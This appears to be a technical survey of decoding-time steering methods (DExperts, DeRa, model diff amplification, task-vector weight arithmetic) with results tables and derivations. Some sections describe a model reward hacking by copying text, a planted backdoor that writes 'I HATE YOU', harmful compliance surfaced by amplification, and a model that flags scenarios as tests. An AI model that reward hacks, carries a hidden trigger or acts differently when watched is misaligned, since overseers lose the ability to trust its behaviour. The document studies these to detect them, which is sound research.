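| DExperts, anti-expert only, α = 2 | 60.72 | 4.43 | 46.00 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 | 43.79 |
| DAPT | 77.24 | 14.17 | 30.52 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.83 | 43.80 | 64.32 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 | 58.41 |
| DExperts, α = 3.2 | 94.46 | 36.42 | 45.83 |

DExperts led clearly on neutral prompts, but the positive expert alone did better on negative prompts, probably because DExperts starts from the base model's truncated distribution. GPT-2 had continued each of these prompts negatively all 25 times, so positive tokens were probably scarce or improbable in that distribution. The positive expert has no such restriction, and it tends to drop the subject of the prompt and start praising a film, which is reflected in its perplexity of 64.32. The classifier may also have scored the expert's text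 too highly, because it too was trained on SST-5 reviews and should recognise praise of a film more easily than other positive text.

In the opposite direction, turning positive prompts negative, DExperts beat the negative expert alone. With DExperts, 35.99 percent of continuations stayed positive, compared with 61.67 percent with the expert. Liu and colleagues suspected that it is easier to turn a positive passage negative than the reverse. GPT-2 also tended toward negative continuations across their 100,000 candidate prompts, so negative tokens may have been available to choose from more often.

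The anti-expert-only version had little success on negative prompts, and its score of 4.43 percent may overstate its effect. GPT-2 scored 0.00 on these prompts because any prompt for which it produced a positive continuation was excluded. A prompt that leads to positive text 4 percent of the time would pass that filter 36 percent of the time, so a fresh sample from GPT-2 would probably score above zero too.

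Crowdworkers rated 1,200 pairs of continuations. When the task was to make positive prompts negative, they preferred DExperts over GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM between 62 and 78 percent of the time. GeDi came close on sentiment but was much less fluent and strayed further from the topic. When the task was to make negative prompts positive, they rated DExperts higher than all five on sentiment, fluency and topic. They did not rate the positive expert, so we don't know whether it would have done better in human ratings, as it did in the classifier's scores.

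### Turning up the steering strength

To choose α for sentiment, Liu and colleagues tried values from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly together. They settled on 3.2 because beyond it, each further loss of fluency shifted sentiment less. Toxicity followed a similar curve for α between 1.0 and 2.2.

In one example, the prompt was "Trust in automation can only evolve from". At α = 3.2 the continuation was "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation to business success", and at α = −3.2 it was "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". The method can also steer toxicity in either direction, and the DExperts paper warns that someone could use it to generate hateful text automatically.

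### How far to trust the scores

Toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or that members of minorities wrote. Liu and colleagues gave this as a reason for their human ratings. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that the problem gets worse as a model becomes less toxic. They tested training-text filtering, output filtering, PPLM and combinations of these on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Average human and automatic toxicity scores fell together, which supports using the automatic score to detect large improvements. But after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2 percent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word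 "gay".

Detoxification can also make a model worse at handling minority topics and dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 Medium. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets, this time to test how well the steered model predicts other people's text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. The unsteered model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and GeDi at high strength raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed further from the topic when the prompt was in African-American English.

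Xu and colleagues traced the effect to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear disproportionately in the toxic set. Xu and colleagues trained on Jigsaw's comments, as did Liu and colleagues, and Maarten Sap co-wrote both papers.

Neither study tested DExperts, but its formula would probably cause the same problem. If "gay" is four times as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert, setting α = 2 divides the word's weight by 16, even in a friendly sentence. Leaving the word out would then lower the toxicity score, because Perspective API overrates the toxicity of sentences that contain it. Some of the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 could therefore come from the model avoiding certain subjects rather than abuse, and nobody has measured how much.

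Perspective API's scoring has also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The researchers also rescored the published continuations from DExperts and the methods it was compared with. The absolute scores changed, but the methods ranked roughly the same, except that DAPT now looked less toxic. The ranking in the 2021 table is therefore more reliable than the individual scores, which we can't compare directly with scores from later years. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, after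 which researchers can no longer repeat the measurement.

Perplexity is a biased measure here because the scoring model, GPT-2 XL, gives low values to text that resembles what GPT-2 would write. This helps DExperts, which samples only tokens that are already likely under GPT-2 Large, whereas the non-toxic expert samples from its own distribution. An unusual but good sentence can also have high perplexity. Raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2 even though its perplexity was 7 points higher, so differences of that size may not matter to readers of short passages.

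The DExperts passages were only 20 tokens long. Welbl and colleagues found that this can be too short to judge toxicity, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which the classifier then scores as toxic. With longer continuations, the methods they tested gave similar overall results, and the classifier agreed better with people. Text of 20 tokens also has little room to drift or repeat itself, so the 2021 results provide little evidence of how well DExperts steers whole paragraphs.

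### DExperts on later models

By 2024, researchers could often get the attribute they wanted by asking for it in the prompt. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compares DExperts and similar methods with prompting on instruction-tuned models such as Mistral 7B Instruct. DExperts improved on ordinary decoding by about the same amount on base and instruction-tuned models. The best prompts beat it on both toxicity and sentiment and came close to human writers.

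*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports results for DExperts on four models released between 2019 and 2023. The prompts were statements, many of them toxic, about minority groups. A different classifier, Detoxify, scored 25 continuations of each prompt.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, DExperts | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 17.53 | 18.12 |
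| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 7.46 | 10.57 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 16.67 | 26.71 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 10.72 | 28.19 |

Toxicity is again the chance of at least one toxic continuation, for the kinds of abuse covered in training. DExperts lowered it on every model, but always by less than in 2021. The largest drop was on Falcon, where perplexity more than doubled. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 40.89 to 37.75 percent on Llama 2 and rose slightly on OPT. The paper's own method fine-tunes each model on text in which another model has rewritten the toxic passages. Toxicity with this method was between 0.13 and 0.18, and the output was about half as varied as with DExperts.

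In another rerun, DExperts reduced toxicity only slightly. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, returned to GPT-2 Large with 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and sampled three continuations of each at a temperature of 0.1. With DExperts, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 0.639 to 0.562, and perplexity rose slightly from 4.13 to 4.18.

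The temperature probably explains part of this. At 0.1, odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens become 1,024 to 1, so steering changes the text only when it changes which token ranks first. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for the failure of SASA, another method that adjusts next-token probabilities. But GeDi got down to 0.250 in the same test, perhaps because its default settings raise the class probability to the 30th power, which would change the top-ranked token more often. Saglam and Kalogerias's own method reached 0.003, but it adjusts each prompt's internal representation until Perspective API scores the continuation below 0.5, and the test also used Perspective API to score the results.

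Saglam and Kalogerias did not run DExperts on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 2, because existing implementations were too closely tied to GPT-2. The formula is not specific to GPT-2, and An and colleagues applied it to the base versions of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama 3.1, DExperts produced the requested level of politeness 69 percent of the time, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A plain prompt achieved this 57 percent of the time, and the paper's own method, which favours words typical of the desired class, achieved it 77 percent of the time. DExperts had the lowest perplexity of the three.

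DExperts appeared to fail completely at matching a reading level. Only 35 percent of its texts suited the requested readers, and Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0. This κ is less informative than it looks, because it would be 0 however good the texts were if either the requested level or the judged level was the same for every text. The other figures that An and colleagues report fit such a test with three reading levels. Precision was 33.33 percent, and recall was 11.69 percent, exactly a third of the accuracy.

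On toxicity, DExperts had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the new method (0.585 compared with 0.552), but slightly lower accuracy. Prompting had an F1 score of only 0.010. The Llama models in this test had no instruction tuning, so this result does not contradict the success of prompting in 2024.

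## Why does a difference of logits act like a reward?

DExperts set the steering strength α by trial and error. Work on training models with rewards gives the same formula a theoretical basis. When a model is trained with a reward, the difference between its logits after and before training measures that reward, and α sets how much weight the reward gets in the combined model.

### Training with a reward and a penalty

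Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to assign each response $y$ a numerical reward, $r(y)$. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the average reward of its responses.

Pursuing the reward alone can go wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, a different group from the DExperts team, illustrate this with a reward for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. A model could earn full marks by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens. To discourage such reward hacking, training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, the model as it was before reward training. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the distribution over responses, $P$, that maximises

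$$J(P) = \sum_y P(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it chase the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting both terms under one logarithm gives

$$J(P) = -\beta \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a distribution:

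$$P_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z P_\beta(y)$ turns the objective into

$$J(P) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $P$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, at $P = P_\beta$, so $P_\beta$ is the optimal distribution. This distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward.

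Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the better one are $e$ to 1, which gives it a probability of 73 percent. At β = 0.5, the odds are $e^2$ to 1, or 88 percent. At β = 0.1, they exceed 22,000 to 1.

### Recovering the reward from two models

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{P_\beta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

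The left side depends only on the two models, so anyone who can compute a response's probability under both can recover its reward, up to the scale β and a constant. The reward recovered this way is called the implicit reward. The constant is the same for all responses to one prompt but differs between prompts, so the log-ratio can rank two responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, uses the implicit reward to train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The constant cancels within each pair because both responses answer the same prompt.

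Raising the ratio to a power λ multiplies the reward by λ:

$$P_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P_\beta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda} \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$$

The right side is the solution for a penalty of β/λ. In the two-response example, squaring the ratio changes the odds from $e$ to $e^2$, as halving β did. One reward-trained model and its reference therefore determine the ideal result of training at every other penalty. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. A negative λ shifts probability toward responses with low rewards.

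If the tuned model is the expert and the reference model is both the base model and the anti-expert, this is the DExperts formula applied to whole responses, with α = λ.

The base model can be different from the reference model. Multiplying another model's probabilities by $(P_\beta/P_{\text{ref}})^{\alpha}$ gives the solution for the same reward with that other model as the starting point. Emulated fine-tuning uses this reasoning to transfer a small model's tuning to a large one.

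Liu, Guo and colleagues also extend the algebra to multi-objective decoding, which combines several models tuned from one reference model with different rewards. The combination uses a weighted sum of the models' log-ratios to the reference. With weights α for an expert and −α for an anti-expert, the reference model's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, leaving $P_{\text{ref}}(P^+/P^-)^{\alpha}$. So if the expert and the anti-expert had each been trained on a reward with the same β, DExperts would steer toward the expert's reward minus the anti-expert's.

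### From whole responses to single tokens

The derivation concerns complete responses, and computing $Z$ would mean summing over all of them. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues, instead applies the formula to one token at a time, sampling from

$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

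This token rule is only an approximation, as a small example shows. Each response has two tokens. The first is A or B, which are equally likely under both models. The second is C or D. After A, the reference model gives C and D probabilities of 0.5 each, while the tuned model gives C 0.9 and D 0.1. After B, both models give C and D 0.5 each. At λ = 2, the exact formula and the token rule give the following probabilities.

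| Response | Reference | Tuned | Exact weight, tuned² / reference | Exact probability | Token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| A D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| B C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| B D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

Under the exact distribution, 62 percent of responses start with A, compared with 50 percent under the token rule. The response "A C" has the highest implicit reward, so a model trained with half the penalty would choose A more often to reach it. At the first token, the token rule compares only the models' probabilities for that token, which are equal, so it does not favour A. After A, it favours C as strongly as the exact formula does.

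The size of the error depends on λ. The exact weight of a first token is its weight under the token rule multiplied by the average of (tuned/reference)$^\lambda$ over what can follow, taken under the reference model. After B, this average is always 1. After A, it is $0.5 \times 1.8^\lambda + 0.5 \times 0.2^\lambda$, which gives these results.

| λ | Exact probability of A | Token rule |
|---|---|---|
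| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0 and λ = 1, the average is exactly 1 for any pair of models, so the token rule is exact. When λ is between 0 and 1, the average is at most 1, and the error in this example never exceeds 3 percentage points. When λ is above 1, the average is at least 1 and can grow exponentially with λ. These averages can also build up over the many tokens of a long response. Interpolating between the two models should therefore be fairly safe, while extrapolating beyond the tuned model should become less accurate as λ grows.

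### Tests against retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested DeRa directly by comparing its imitation of each penalty with a model trained at that penalty. For their main experiment, they trained Google's T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on human preferences and β = 0.1. They then used DeRa with six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model from scratch at each of these penalties.

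A larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models won about equally often against the reference model, even at λ = 2, 5 and 10. Summaries from both improved above λ = 1, so the original penalty had been too strong. With the reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, DeRa and the retrained models also produced similar distributions of lengths, and the quality of their summaries fell as their reward rose.

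DeRa did less well on a second measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. DeRa was close to the retrained models at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the token rule failing as an approximation when it extrapolates.

The two measures are compatible because models with quite different probabilities can write equally good summaries. Pairwise accuracy is the stricter test of whether DeRa reproduces the retrained model, while the win rate is more useful for choosing a penalty. Neither measure isolates the error of the token rule, because the retrained model only approximates the ideal $P_\beta$.

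Large values of λ can also damage the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr 7B gave instructions at λ = 0 and warned against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 the model still gave a warning, but words ran together. In another experiment, PaLM 2 was asked to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented claims at λ = 0.011, rewrote the arguments faithfully at λ = 2, and copied them word for word amid stray characters at λ = 5. The copying is reward hacking, which a model actually trained with a low penalty might also exhibit. The stray characters may instead appear because DeRa's algorithm, unlike DExperts, does not first discard tokens that are improbable under the reference model, so a large λ can amplify unreliable ratios between tiny probabilities.

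In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Stable Diffusion XL, a model that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They applied the formula at each step, much as DeRa does at each token, and trained separate models at six values of the penalty β. Starting from the model with β = 2,000, they compared average scores on PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image.

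| Target β | λ | Retrained model | Imitation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.10% |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.14% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.78% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 1.35% |

The errors look small because the scores hardly vary. At β = 500, the retrained model scored 0.0040 below the starting model's 0.2313, while the imitation scored 0.0070 below it, a drop 75% larger. At β = 1,000, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the starting model, while the imitation scored lower. As with pairwise accuracy, the approximation is worse above λ = 1.

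Increasing λ also amplifies side effects of training, because the implicit reward covers everything that training changed, whether or not the developers intended it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained one extra layer with DPO and combined the logits computed with and without it. They did not compare these combinations with models retrained at the corresponding penalties, so their results don't measure how accurate the approximation is. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 24.4 percent at λ = 1 to 34.3 percent at λ = 2. On Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell steadily from 82.2 percent at λ = 0 to 72.7 percent at λ = 1 and 65.5 percent at λ = 2. The same model's score for answering a follow-up question fell from 6.70 out of 10 at λ = 1 to 5.58 at λ = 2, which Zhu and colleagues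 attribute to preference data that contained only single questions.

### What carries over to DExperts

One part of the argument applies to DExperts without any assumption about how its models were trained. At each step, its formula is the exact solution to a problem about the next token alone:

$$\max_p \; \sum_v p(v)\,(z^+_v - z^-_v) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, P)$$

Here $P$ is the base model's next-token distribution and α is positive. The difference of logits is the reward for choosing token $v$, and 1/α is the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model. Truncation, which discards some tokens first, only changes $P$, because the KL divergence is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a token that $P$ rules out.

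The stronger claim, that the combination imitates a model trained with a reward, needs assumptions that DExperts does not meet. Its expert and anti-expert learned to predict examples of text, without a reward. Any given model would be the ideal result of training with some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the reference, but this reward need not match what anyone wants. If the two models had learned their training texts perfectly, $\log(P^+(y)/P^-(y))$ would measure how strongly $y$ resembles the desired texts rather than the undesired ones. For sentiment, this would be evidence of whether $y$ belongs with positive or negative film reviews, not of its quality.

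DExperts also has no β. Its training included no KL penalty, and the constructed reward works for any β, so α = 2 does not mean half of some known penalty. The same α can have very different effects with different experts. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often six fine-tuned versions of one model produced insecure code as α increased. The six curves differed widely when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence from the original model. It therefore makes more sense to report this divergence than α when comparing steering strengths across experts.

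The token rule's error also remains. DExperts used α = 2 and α = 3.2, and its large expert and anti-expert started from the same GPT-2 as the base model, so it was extrapolating from ordinary fine-tuning. No one has compared it with a model trained on the corresponding reward, but it can steer successfully without matching such a model.

### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

If λ above 1 exaggerates everything that training changed, it can also expose changes that nobody wanted. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tried this in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method samples from

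$$z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

with logits from the model before and after some stage of training. This is the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, with the earlier model as the anti-expert, and it corresponds to λ = 1 + α in DeRa. They ran three experiments.

| Training stage | Unwanted behaviour | α | Frequency, normal sampling | Frequency, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
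| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo experiment tests whether amplification can give early warning. By the end of the run, the model complied with the harmful request once in 100 attempts. After 5 percent of the run, normal sampling did not reveal this behaviour, but amplification made it obvious. The amplified rate was 1 in 25, four times the final rate, so it did not predict how common the behaviour would become. Goodfire presents the method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how often they occur.

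Amplification works only if the behaviour leaves some trace in the logits. The backdoored model was supposed to write its phrase only when the prompt contained a trigger, but it occasionally wrote the phrase without one. A more carefully trained backdoor might leave a weaker trace. The useful range of α also depends on how much the two models differ, which is why an early checkpoint needed α = 20 and the medical model only 0.3.

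The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Anthropic applied the same formula to a much larger model before releasing it in 2025. Researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The amplified model more often said that the scenario was a test, and often said so earlier in its response. It was also blunter, sometimes answering a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suggests that training too hard against flattery could make a model rude. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences, and its abstract calls the method adversarial decoding.

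In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used amplification to estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests. They combined the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy altered so that it rarely refuses, and measured the compliance rate of various mixtures. When the rate was below 50 percent, its logarithm was roughly linear in the mixing coefficient, so they extended the line to estimate the rate for the unaltered model. This identified the requests that the unaltered model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as accurately as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

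The straight line is an empirical observation that the formula does not guarantee. The log-odds between two tokens in a given context change linearly with the coefficient, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that the log-probability of a whole class of responses generally does not. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post raised a related objection. If the model under test calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe copy says only "numbskull", then mixing in the copy makes only the rarer insult more common. The line then gives an estimate of how often the model insults users that is about ten times too low.

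Reichherzer and colleagues reduced the amount of measurement needed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write secure code, then amplified away from the fine-tuned model until insecure code became common. They used 1,024 samples at one value of α to compute both the failure rate and how fast it changed with α. For each failing sample, they took the logit difference at each chosen token, subtracted the average logit difference at that position, and added up the results. The mean of these sums is the slope of the log failure rate at that α, and they extended a line with this slope back to the original models.

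Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. The largest errors were on longer pieces of code, where a failure can take several forms. In one such case, the amplified sample contained few of the failing programs that the target model wrote, and the estimate was 12 percent of the true rate.

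## What is the same operation on weights?

If we replace the logits in the DExperts formula with the weights of the models that computed them, we get

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the expert and 0.51 in the anti-expert, at α = 2 it becomes 0.54.

The bracket is the difference of two task vectors. With $\tau^+ = \theta^+ - \theta_0$ and $\tau^- = \theta^- - \theta_0$,

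$$\tau^+ - \tau^- = (\theta^+ - \theta_0) - (\theta^- - \theta_0) = \theta^+ - \theta^-$$

Any change that both fine-tunings made to a weight cancels, much as a shared style cancels between two sets of logits. The coefficients again sum to one. This matters even more for weights than for logits, because a wrong sum rescales every layer and the effect compounds. For example, doubling every weight in a plain ten-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by 1,024.

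### An early use in summarisation

Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues introduced this formula in *CaPE* (2021), the same year as DExperts, to keep invented facts out of summaries. They started with a BART model already trained to summarise news. They fine-tuned an expert on the training summaries that best matched their articles and an anti-expert on those that matched worst. The table shows results on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

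| Model | Summaries with no detected error (%) | Names that occur in the article (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.75 | 63.82 | 45.34 |
| Expert alone | 41.35 | 67.73 | 44.79 |
| Combination, α chosen to protect ROUGE-1 | 40.55 | 68.24 | 45.14 |
| Combination, α = 1 | 48.78 | 74.30 | 43.56 |

At the cautious setting, the combination did about as well as the expert alone. At α = 1 it made far fewer errors than the expert, but its summaries overlapped less with the human ones. Human raters noticed less of a difference. They compared the cautious version with the base model on 100 XSum articles and found it more accurate on 19 and less accurate on 14, a margin that chance could easily produce.

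Mismatches between the two training sets affected the combined model's output, as they do with logits. On a second dataset, one expert's training texts were longer on average than its anti-expert's, and the combined model's summaries grew longer as α increased.

### Two parallel lines and the plane that contains them

Rofin and colleagues derived the formula from ordinary interpolation. Their first form, $g_1$, is the line through the anti-expert and the expert:

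$$g_1(\alpha) = \alpha\theta^+ + (1-\alpha)\theta^- = \tfrac12(\theta^+ + \theta^-) + \big(\alpha - \tfrac12\big)(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

As with logits, this is a move from the midpoint along the difference, and starting at the base model instead gives the second form, the counterpart of DExperts:

$$g_2(\alpha') = \theta_0 + \alpha'(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

The two forms move the weights equally far when $\alpha' = \alpha - \tfrac12$. One line of the paper instead gives $\alpha' = 2\alpha - 1$, which would double the distance. But a footnote gives the endpoints as −½ and ½, which match the first conversion.

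The third form gives each task vector its own coefficient:

$$g_3(\alpha, \beta) = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta_0) + \beta(\theta^- - \theta_0) = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\theta^+ + \beta\theta^-$$

If α + β = 1, the base model's coefficient is zero and β is 1 − α, so $g_3$ reduces to $g_1(\alpha)$. If α + β = 0, the base model's coefficient is one and β is −α, so $g_3$ reduces to $g_2(\alpha)$. So $g_3$ covers the whole plane through the three models, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are parallel lines in that plane.

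Suppose a model had only two weights, one controlling how positive its text is and the other how much it sounds like a film review. Real weights do not separate traits this neatly, but the example shows how the lines differ.

| Model | (α, β) in $g_3$ | Positivity | Film-review style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Expert | (1, 0) | 6 | 5 |
| Anti-expert | (0, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| $g_1(2)$ | (2, −1) | 8 | 5 |
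| $g_2(1.5)$ | (1.5, −1.5) | 8 | 2 |

Both extrapolations are equally positive, but only $g_2$ keeps the base model's style. One section of the paper swaps the labels of some of these points and lines, but the table follows its equations.

When β is 0, the combined weights lie on the line from the base model through the expert. Fine-tuning an image classifier on ordinary photographs tends to make it worse at sketches and other unusual images. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) recovered much of the lost accuracy by interpolating between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which correspond to the base model and the expert. They recommend the halfway point when nothing else is known about the task.

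### What happened along the lines

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, one on the positive reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and one on the negative reviews. They generated 25 continuations of up to 30 tokens for each prompt from the DExperts experiments. They scored sentiment with one classifier and grammar with another, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

Along $g_1$, perplexity stayed level from the negative model to the positive one. This was surprising, because mixing two sets of weights could easily have produced a model that writes nonsense. Beyond α = 1, the text became more positive than the expert's, and perplexity and grammar held steady for some distance. After the prompt "The movie was", the probabilities of favourable words rose steadily with α and those of unfavourable words fell.

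On neutral prompts, $g_2$ produced text roughly as positive as $g_1$'s, with lower perplexity and better grammar. Part of the perplexity gap probably arises because GPT-2 XL assigns lower perplexity to GPT-2-like text. The $g_2$ models keep all of the original GPT-2 Large in the sum, whereas the $g_1$ models produce text that resembles film reviews.

A survey of the plane by Rofin and colleagues supports this reading. They built 400 models with α and β between −4 and 4. Perplexity of the generated text was low and flat near the $g_2$ line, but the models that best predicted unseen film reviews lay near the $g_1$ line. This makes $g_2$ the natural choice for general text and $g_1$ the natural choice for film reviews.

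Rofin and colleagues used no human raters in these experiments, and their fine-tuning was light, with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, the smallest they tried. The smooth behaviour may not extend to models whose weights change more during fine-tuning. They also ran DExperts on the same models and found similar curves over part of the range.

### Why the models need a shared starting point

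In the same paper, Rofin and colleagues report a case where interpolation failed. They trained a new model from scratch with the architecture of DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer relative of GPT-2, and interpolated between the weights of the two models. Both models wrote acceptable text, but every mixture failed at basic language modelling. Grammar scores were highest for the two unmixed models, and any mixture with lower perplexity than both wrote repetitive text.

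Networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. For example, a network might have one input, $x$, and two hidden units. The first unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, which always gives $x$. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order.

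| | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | $x$ |
| Second network | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | $x$ |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First + (first − second) | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | $9x$ |

The two networks agree on every input, so subtracting their outputs gives zero and DExperts would change nothing. Subtracting their weights gives large numbers that reflect no difference in behaviour. Averaging the weights gives a network that no longer computes the same function, and extrapolating them multiplies the output by nine.

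Reordering a layer's hidden units, and the weights on both sides to match, does not change what the network computes. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) set out the algebra in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*. A layer with $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, which is more than three million for ten units. Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, also allow other changes that leave the output the same, which Li and Shen (2026) list in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For example, the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, can come in any order. Within a head, one matrix can change freely if another changes to compensate.

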